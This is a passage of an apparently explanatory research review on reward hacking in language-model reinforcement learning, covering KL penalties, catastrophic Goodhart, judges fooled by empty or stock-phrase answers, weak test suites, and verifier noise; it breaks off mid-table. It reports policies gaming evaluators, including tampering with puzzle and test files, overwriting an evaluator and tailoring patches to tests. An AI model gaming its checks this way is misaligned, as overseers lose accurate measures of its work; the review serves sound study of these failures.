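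They also argue that, for an agent that acts over many steps, developers should measure its distance from the base policy by comparing the situations the two policies reach (their occupancy measures). Comparing the policies' choices at each step can miss a large change. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

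The evaluator in that simulation put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599 (all scores are in thousands). With a KL penalty on actions, the true reward ended at −73.4, about where it began, while a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions raised it to −47.6. Training on the true reward reached −43.4. These results use the best β for each method, which a developer would have trouble finding without being able to measure the true reward.

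The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, so the researchers compared only KL and chi-squared penalties in that setting. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94, so the ordinary KL penalty provided most of the benefit.

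### Enormous errors and strings of nonsense

The exploit in the first example earned only 1 extra point, but a reward model's scores may have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when some errors are enormous. It treats the evaluator's reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

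In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the evaluator's rewards have such a distribution under the base policy, some policies achieve an average reward as high as one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To see why, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. A policy can raise its average reward by at least 10 points in any of these ways:

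| Errors it makes more frequent | Their base probability | Their new probability | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| Above 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The larger the evaluator's errors, the less often the policy has to exploit them to reach a high measured reward, and its KL divergence from the base policy falls almost as fast as the frequency of exploitation. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a policy does no better on it than the base policy, because nearly all of its outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The mistakes stay rare in the policy's outputs but account for the whole improvement in measured reward, so training achieves nothing useful.

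The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, which could still raise the true reward. They note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, so it cannot arise with a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1.

In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, large values become rare much faster than in a heavy-tailed one. A small KL divergence can then produce only a small gain in average reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

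The assumption that errors are independent of quality is a demanding one. Kwa and colleagues describe an evaluator whose errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for outputs of middling quality. Picking the highest-scoring outputs then favours middling ones, because only those can be greatly overrated. The errors in this example are light-tailed, so light tails alone do not make strong optimization safe.

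Kwa and colleagues then tested real reward models on 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for a string that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual outputs, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰.

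A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. (The paper reports 0.026, but its inputs give 0.019.) With the same divergence, a policy could use an exploit in 97% of its outputs if the chat model already used it in one output in a million. The experiment is good evidence for the optimists' view that an ordinary KL penalty keeps a policy away from nonsense. It provides little evidence about fluent mistakes, such as a confident but false answer, which pretraining may already have made likely. If the base policy gives such an answer once in a hundred attempts, a policy could give it every time with a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats.

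An earlier experiment suggests that reward models' errors are not independent of the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies on one reward model and graded them with a second that stood in for the true reward. The two models' scores agreed closely on the base policy's outputs. As the trained policy's KL divergence from the base policy grew, the second model's score rose at first and then fell, roughly along an upside-down parabola.

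Kwa and colleagues' theorem predicts no such fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. They think the errors are probably not independent, because whatever makes a reward model overrate an output also tends to make the output bad. They acknowledge that the reward models in the earlier experiment may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

### Simple behaviour in new situations

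The limits above measure distance from the base policy, which is only a prediction of how people write. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) found that staying close to this prediction does not, in general, keep a policy close to how people actually behave. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but a model of them gives it a 1% chance because the data do not rule it out. A policy that matches the model, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the people.

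Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computer program that could be producing people's behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and the imitator updates the weights according to how well each program predicts what people do.

Suppose a program has predicted people well, and we add a rule that makes it pursue the highest reward once a certain event occurs. If the event has never happened, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so past data can't favour either. If the rule adds 20 bits to each program, the modified programs together keep at least a 2⁻²⁰ share of the imitator's total weight, about one part in a million. A policy can then start following the rule when the event occurs, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most 13.9 nats, no matter how long it continues.

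Twenty bits is only an illustration, since the rule has to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. The penalty does not depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extremely slow.

They looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. After each of the student's replies, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate model's rating of how positive the reply was.

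The researchers first tried a penalty with a fixed β but could not find a value that worked. When the policy discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a β large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. The formula for the best policy predicts this kind of sudden switch. They therefore imposed a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens.

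With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. It used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, because the base policy predicts more silences once a conversation contains several. With 10 nats, the teacher's behavior changed in the same direction, but it produced silence less reliably.

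Another AI model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and preferred the base policy's teacher to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher 82.3% of the time.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something the base policy does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy moved further from real conversations than its KL divergence from the base policy indicates.

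With the same total KL budget, silences were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. Developers who watch KL per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour, because the same total KL gives a lower average over a longer text.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues say that today's models and training are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, and that the ideal imitator is unrealistic. The silent teacher shows that a policy can switch to simple behaviour that people would not show while incurring only a small KL penalty. The theorem's more alarming applications also require that high-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the experiment does not show. The reward was also crude, since it was the same for silence as for a neutral conversation.

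They suggest replacing the base policy with a more cautious imitator. It would assign each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, so the policy could never take an action that one of those hypotheses ruled out. The imitator would have to ask a person for help whenever the hypotheses disagreed too much. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and they accept that it might prevent a policy from far exceeding human performance.

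### How well penalties work in training

Experiments on small models suggest that the value of a KL penalty depends heavily on the evaluator. Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared several evaluators on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Both groups also tested a replacement for the penalty.

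| Evaluator and task | Measure | No penalty | KL penalty | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, summaries (Xu and colleagues) | Wins against human summaries | 7.2% | 40.2% | 40.8% |
| Reward model, instructions, 3 billion parameters (Ackermann and colleagues) | Wins against reference answers | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| AI judge, maths, 1.5 billion parameters (Ackermann and colleagues) | Correct answers | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
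| Fixed rule, maths, 1.5 billion parameters (Ackermann and colleagues) | Correct answers | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Fixed rule, maths, 0.5 billion parameters (Ackermann and colleagues) | Correct answers | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The penalty made the most difference with the AI judge, which saw the correct answer but could still be fooled. Without a penalty, models learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. A KL penalty should suppress such unlikely outputs. Models had much less to exploit when a fixed rule compared their final answer with the correct one, and there the penalty was useless or harmful.

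Xu and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a pessimistic reward model. They repeatedly drew up to 64 outputs from a policy, selected the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the reward model to lower that output's score relative to ordinary outputs. They also trained it to keep predicting people's recorded choices, which stopped it from giving every output a low score. A policy trained on this reward model without a KL penalty ended 114 nats from its starting point and still won 40.8% of comparisons. Adding a penalty reduced the win rate to 36.0%.

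With the ordinary reward model, the policy trained without a penalty reached a KL divergence of 193 nats from the base policy and had a win rate of only 7.2%. A large KL divergence is therefore a warning sign only when the reward model is unreliable far from the base policy. Xu and colleagues tested only small models on two tasks, so it is unclear how well their method would resist exploitation by a stronger policy.

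Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters. They reason that an evaluator's mistakes often form narrow peaks. If two outputs mean nearly the same thing but receive very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. Their proof assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text doesn't. They also warn that the method could favour a broad region of consistently wrong scores. A general preference for confident answers might create such a region, so the method may be less effective against the fluent mistakes that a KL penalty also misses.

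Another way to loosen the penalty is to measure distance from a recent copy of the policy instead of the base policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference this way raised a small model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also show that, in theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as the best policy under a single penalty with β divided by the number of resets. Ten resets at β = 0.5 would therefore be equivalent to β = 0.05, at which the one-in-a-million exploit takes over. The resets still improved the results, which suggests that, in this experiment, either the evaluator had no such exploit with a low KL penalty or training did not find it.

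He and colleagues apply the KL penalty selectively when training image generators. They compare how the evaluator and two other reward models rank each image, and penalize only the images that the evaluator ranks unusually high. Penalizing about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking in their tests. The method can work only if the other reward models do not share the evaluator's mistakes.

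### Penalties in current training

Many developers now use a very small KL penalty or none. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies the textbook, explains that early RLHF systems automatically adjusted the penalty's coefficient, β, to keep KL near a target. Developers later turned to small fixed values, and many recipes for training reasoning with verifiable rewards have no KL term. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have not used one. Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe in a model that operates a computer terminal, but it also lowered the reward, so their final recipe sets β to zero.

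Lambert argues that developers can do this because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Reinforcement learning also tends to find solutions close to the starting policy even without a penalty, but Xu and colleagues' policy still moved 193 nats towards bad summaries.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) argues that one reason to drop the KL penalty is that it discourages new ways of reasoning as well as nonsense, because the penalty on a word grows without limit as the base policy's probability of writing it approaches zero. In the paper's experiments, models trained without the penalty improved more on maths, although the penalty helped models stay factual and avoid overconfidence.

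*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found no fixed β that gave both stability and progress. The study continued training a maths model from its best point, just before its accuracy on new problems began to fall. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a value of 1 prevented it but stopped the model from improving. The evaluator checked answers correctly, but accuracy fell because the model had settled on a narrow set of methods that worked on the training problems. The KL penalty for this narrowing is small if the base policy already used those methods often. For example, if the base policy used a method on a tenth of its attempts, always using that method gives a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats.

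Developers who keep a KL penalty in this kind of training often do so for stability. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, reports that in tests on a smaller model without the penalty, rewards crashed after the probabilities computed during training drifted from those of the system generating the outputs. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse. The penalty it used measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest outputs, so it limited each update but did not tie the policy to a fixed starting point.

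Small values of β offer little protection. Under the formula for the best policy, an exploit worth 1 extra point dominates the policy's outputs once its base probability exceeds e^(−1/β).

| β | Where it was used | Base probability above which the exploit takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | open-instruct, an open-source training library that Lambert cites | 1 in 485 million |
| 0.005 | Tests on small coding models in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) | 1 in 10⁸⁷ |
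| 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1, according to Huang and colleagues | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |

GRPO weakens the penalty further by giving rare successes large advantages. If one output in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about 3 points higher than the others', so the penalty per nat is about a third as large relative to the reward.

At β = 0.001, a policy could increase its total reward, even after the KL penalty, by always writing the nonsense string that Kwa and colleagues found. The string would add 1.9 points of reward, while the KL divergence of 1,340 nats would incur a penalty of only 1.34 points. DeepSeek-R1's developers used this β with different rewards, so the calculation illustrates only the size of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues found the string with a search method that used the reward model's gradients. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning would have to write such a string by chance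 before training could reinforce it.

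## How often do evaluators err, and can a model find the errors?

A KL penalty works best against exploits that the base policy almost never uses, so how much it helps depends on which mistakes evaluators make. Researchers have measured these mistakes by checking verdicts on ordinary outputs and by searching for outputs that fool the evaluator. Searching usually yields a much higher error rate.

### Answer checkers and test suites

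The simplest evaluators use fixed rules to compare a final answer with a stored one, and they mostly err by rejecting correct work. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that such checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct maths answers and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and many of these differed from the stored answer only in language, format or notation. These errors slow learning, but they do not reward a policy for failing the task.

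Answer checkers have some false positives. For example, one checker accepts answers that are off by 1 when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A policy would gain little from this, because it would almost have to solve the problem to get that close.

Test suites more often accept wrong work, because they check only a few inputs. The most closely studied suites belong to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the project's code) and succeeds if the patched code passes the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks. One in five patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

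Stricter tests can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were at first tied to details of the reference fix, the patch the project's developers wrote. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the reference fix, and overturned 26.8% of the passing results.

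These rates depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches from the training data of an open coding model. The model's developers had kept each patch because it passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that were not copies of the reference fix:

- 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input.
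- 19.4% behaved differently on an input that the bug report described.
- 6.9% were wrong fixes in the judgement of an AI reviewer, which considered most of the other differences on described inputs harmless.

No person checked the AI reviewer's verdicts, and a second AI reviewer was stricter. If the true rate is near 7%, accepted errors are a small but not negligible share of the rewarded patches in this data.

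### What a deliberate search finds

Rajan also asked AI models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bugs. In most runs, Rajan gave the model the start of the reference fix as an example of what not to write.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the reference fix | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input the bug report described |
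|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the evaluator. The last row is closest to a policy's position in training, because a policy does not see the reference fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier version of the audit, in which the rate was 18.4% after one attempt and 28.5% after repeated attempts. Rajan lowered the second figure to 22.4% after finding that three of the tasks had accepted only the reference fix.

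Models do not necessarily cheat on every task where cheating is possible. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks. Five leading models that had not been told to cheat submitted 1,344 passing patches, and Rajan's reviewers confirmed only 12 of them (0.9%) as wrong. Both figures are lower bounds, and they are not directly comparable because the first counts tasks and the second counts patches. Still, they suggest that models leave many exploitable errors unused when they are not told to cheat.

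AI judges accept wrong answers more often than fixed rules do. Gupta and Joshi report that, on the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and an AI judge accepted 33.6% of them. Searching for errors turns up far worse cases. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten responses that contained no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing a solution. The judges could see the correct answer. The table compares how often they approved these responses with how well they agreed with people on ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

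| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses approved, on average | Highest rate for one response on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B agreed with people about equally well, yet the share of empty responses they approved ranged from 0.1% to 66.8%. Auditing them on ordinary answers would not have revealed this difference. Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM-7B by adding 20,000 openings with no content, all marked as wrong, to a judge's training data.

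Newer judges vary just as widely. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two judges released in 2026 on 14 kinds of degenerate answer. One judge accepted one particular kind on 84.7% of problems, while the other accepted no kind on more than 1.5%.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test set, more than 90% of questions had at least one short string that fooled the judge. This is close to a worst case, because only one string in a large pool had to work and it replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead added the strings to a wrong solution, the rate was at most 23% for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families but reached 58% for Omni-Judge.

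### When training finds the error

People who search for evaluator failures know what they are looking for, whereas training can reinforce only what the policy happens to write. Optimists can therefore accept all of these rates and still expect pretraining to keep the policy from finding most errors.

Zhao and colleagues began their study because one of their own training runs went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The trained policy answered 94.26% of 5,000 new questions with only the same stock opening phrase, and the judge approved about 90% of its responses. The run's KL penalty (β = 0.01) was far too small to discourage a short, ordinary phrase. This single run shows that the failure can happen without anyone planting it, but not how often it does.

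Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a policy with half a billion parameters on maths problems, using a judge with 30 billion. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the policy's 8,000 outputs. Five of ten runs collapsed on one set of problems and three of ten on an easier set, which gives a rough frequency of collapse. Most of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

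"Collapse" covers a wide range of outcomes, since the threshold of 200 outputs is only 2.5% of the total. On the harder set, the average run had 655 accepted errors but the median run had only 168, so a few runs accounted for most of the errors. Three runs with a larger, 7-billion-parameter policy had between 96 and 191 accepted errors each. None reached the threshold, apparently because the larger policy could earn more of its reward by solving problems.

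Li and colleagues then hardened the judge by training it to reject strings that their search had found. None of the 20 runs with the hardened judge collapsed, and the average number of accepted errors on the harder set fell from 655 to 42. The judge also stopped approving most empty outputs, which suggests that hardening can protect against exploits beyond the ones a developer has found. But when they hardened Omni-Judge and searched again, new strings still fooled it on 12% to 31% of questions, depending on the hardening method.

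The search results poorly predicted which judges a policy would exploit. Before hardening, the discovered strings fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of questions in three of four test sets, but the small policy never found them and training did not collapse. The same strings fooled another judge, general-verifier, on less than 4% of questions, yet all five runs with that judge collapsed. General-verifier sometimes made up an answer for a solution that had been cut short and then approved that answer, and a small policy can produce unfinished solutions without any search.

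### How common an exploit has to be

Lyu and colleagues measured how often a policy has to produce an exploit before it learns the exploit in training. They multiplied the share of the starting policy's outputs that used an exploit by the share of those outputs that the judge would accept. Each training step used 256 outputs, so an exploit that appeared in 4% of outputs and was accepted 60% of the time would earn about six rewards per step at first.

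The ordinary starting policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was far below this rate. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses, about one in 10,000, matched any of the 14 kinds of degenerate answer. That is as rare as the answer table in the first section's example. When the researchers trained this policy against a vulnerable judge for 300 steps, no exploit took hold.

They therefore added the exploits to the policy's earlier training data at different rates. Twelve of 36 main runs then developed an exploit. In all twelve, the exploit with the highest expected number of rewards per step spread first. The exploit that the judge accepted most readily spread first in only six. No exploit spread in the main runs if it began with fewer than 1.92 rewards per step, or 0.75% of outputs.

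This supports the optimists' point about pretraining, at least for short runs. Exploits spread after being rewarded roughly 230 to 800 times. The ordinary policy produces an exploit in one output in 10,000, so reaching that threshold would take thousands of steps, even if the judge accepted every exploit. The threshold comes from one small model on maths problems and is unlikely to be universal. Lyu and colleagues could also detect only the kinds of exploit they already knew about.

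In several runs, a second exploit replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Some of these later exploits spread even though their starting rates were below the threshold. An audit of the starting policy may therefore find the first exploit but miss the one that eventually dominates.

### How hacking gets into the starting policy

Developers often begin by training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. If the stronger model sometimes cheats, the imitator may already be able to use the same exploit when reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files.

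With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to tamper. The researchers then trained the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began to cheat heavily within about 100 steps and cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Two others cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

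Some of the models' resistance to cheating came from seeing too few examples of it. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that had cheated less than 20% of the time, cheated about 80% of the time when at least 5% of a smaller set of examples showed cheating. The examples also seem to have influenced how models cheated. A model that had imitated o4-mini disabled the test, while one that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

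The initial filter made the same mistake as the later reward because both relied on the test. Gupta and Joshi note that filtering the imitated solutions by true reward removes the inherited cheating. This was easy in an arithmetic puzzle but is harder for real software. The 6.9% of wrong fixes that Rajan found had passed the same kind of filter. Most real wrong fixes may be genuine attempts that failed, but a few of those patches were tailored to the tests, including one that detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers.

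### Hard tasks and long runs

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, exploits spread only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None spread on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even when the exploit started well above the threshold. GRPO gives a rare success more weight, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem that it had on an easy one. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

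When models rarely succeed honestly, they can also return to an exploit that training seemed to have eliminated. Wu and Tang trained models to write code in a setting where they could overwrite the evaluator (*From Rebound to Remedy*, 2026, as described by Gupta and Joshi). The models first tried to overwrite it and failed, then went back to ordinary solutions. Later they tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions earned little reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the problems. A developer who stopped monitoring when the models first went back to ordinary solutions would have concluded that they couldn't exploit the evaluator.

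The time a policy needs to exploit an evaluator's error varies widely, even when the error is certain to exist. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted eight known biases in AI judges that scored outputs against lists of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases that were less closely related to the task took longer to exploit. Gupta and Joshi caution that several studies, including this one, rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

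A 300-step experiment might have missed several of these exploits. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before scoring improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their scores rose sharply. A stronger judge that was not used in training also rated the policies highly. Gupta and Joshi interpret this as the policies learning to fool both judges.

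Large training runs turn up mistakes that earlier audits miss. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited the training tasks before the run but still merged 305 fixes across 114 sets of tasks during it. Some tasks had exposed the answer to the model and others were broken, so the number of fixes is not a count of exploits.

A false positive is therefore easiest to find when it looks like ordinary text, the starting policy already produces it, honest reward is scarce, and earlier training data contain examples of it. The nonsense string that fooled Starling meets none of these conditions. A policy probably won't find the answer table in a short run on easy tasks, but it could if the tasks were hard or it had imitated a few hundred examples. Fluent mistakes need the least searching. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a policy wrote out the sum 5 + 8 + 28 in a clear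 sentence and gave the total as 31. The judge approved it despite having the reference answer of 41.

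## Does the error rate predict what training does?

When a verifier's errors are random, the rates at which it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones largely predict how training will turn out. These rates can be badly misleading if the errors are systematic, because training may change the rates.

### Why random errors average out

Take a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, in each case at random. A correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so correct answers have a lead of 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the lead is

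J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call J Youden's index. GRPO responds only to differences between rewards, and random errors shrink the average reward difference between correct and wrong outputs to J times its error-free size. If J is positive, a policy can raise its expected reward only by being right more often.

*Rate or Fate?* derives what follows for GRPO in an idealized model with small training steps and no KL penalty. Let p be the share of wrong outputs, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate. If the policy chooses between one correct and one wrong output,

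rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

When J is positive, the share of wrong outputs keeps falling towards zero, however noisy the verifier. Noise only slows learning in this case. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. When J is zero, the share shows no trend, and when J is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly reversing some of the test suite's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The results below are averages of five runs after 1,410 steps.

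| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. However, the noisy runs ended well below the clean one, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would have caught up.

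False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. GRPO's division by σ may explain part of this. At the start, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of outputs, so σ is 0.19, while the verifier with only false positives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44. The same lead of 0.3 produces a larger advantage when divided by the smaller σ. In theory, false negatives should do more harm late in training, because wrong outputs eventually disappear faster without them.

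With a KL penalty, random errors lower accuracy even in the long run. Training to the best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J ÷ β). If the base policy is right 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy is right 99.98% of the time with a perfect verifier (J = 1) but only 83% at J = 0.3.

### Reversing whole groups of verdicts

Verifier errors often affect several outputs at once. For example, a wrong entry in an answer key can lead to wrong verdicts on every answer to that question. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studied an extreme version of this. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP tasks with three tests each, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. With probability p, they reversed every test result for all 16 programs in a group.

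A full reversal turns a reward of r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage. If A is a program's advantage without noise, its expected advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

This factor equals J when both error rates are p. When p is below 50%, the average push is in the right direction.

The clean runs scored 0.890 out of 1 on 90 other tasks, averaged over two evaluations late in training. The table shows how much lower the noisy runs scored.

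| Groups reversed | Runs | Change in score, in points out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The losses at error rates up to 20% look negligible, but the intervals allow for losses of about 3 or 4 points. They also cover only variation between training runs, and a different set of 90 tasks might give different results. The researchers never reversed the 0.25-point penalty for failing to put a program in a code block, so that part of the reward was always reliable, and some of the improvement under noise may have been in formatting.

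Even when errors are random, their rate does not fully predict the result of training. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual test results, the final score was 0.852, compared with 0.883 when they reversed all the results in 10% of groups. The average reward for a given program is the same in both cases. However, reversing a whole group either preserves or reverses the ranking of its programs, while reversing individual results scrambles the ranking within the group. Only two runs reversed individual results, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

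Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported even greater tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise, according to Gupta and Joshi. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. J was 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

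Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up. They point out that this method leaves out a verifier's persistent blind spots, which more training does not average out.

They also trained two models with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the clean runs' 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the true score then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct test results, but more of the smaller judge's acceptances were mistakes. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

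### Errors with a pattern

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can generate such problems without limit and check every answer exactly, so they could track the true reward throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. Both models started at about 20% correct.

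They observed four outcomes:

- Ideal: the verifier makes practically no errors, and the policy learns normally.
- Delay: the policy learns more slowly but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: the policy improves, then stops short of the level it would have reached.
- Collapse: the policy gets worse, sometimes until it is almost always wrong.

The table shows how often each trained model was right on 500 new problems.

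| Planted error | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
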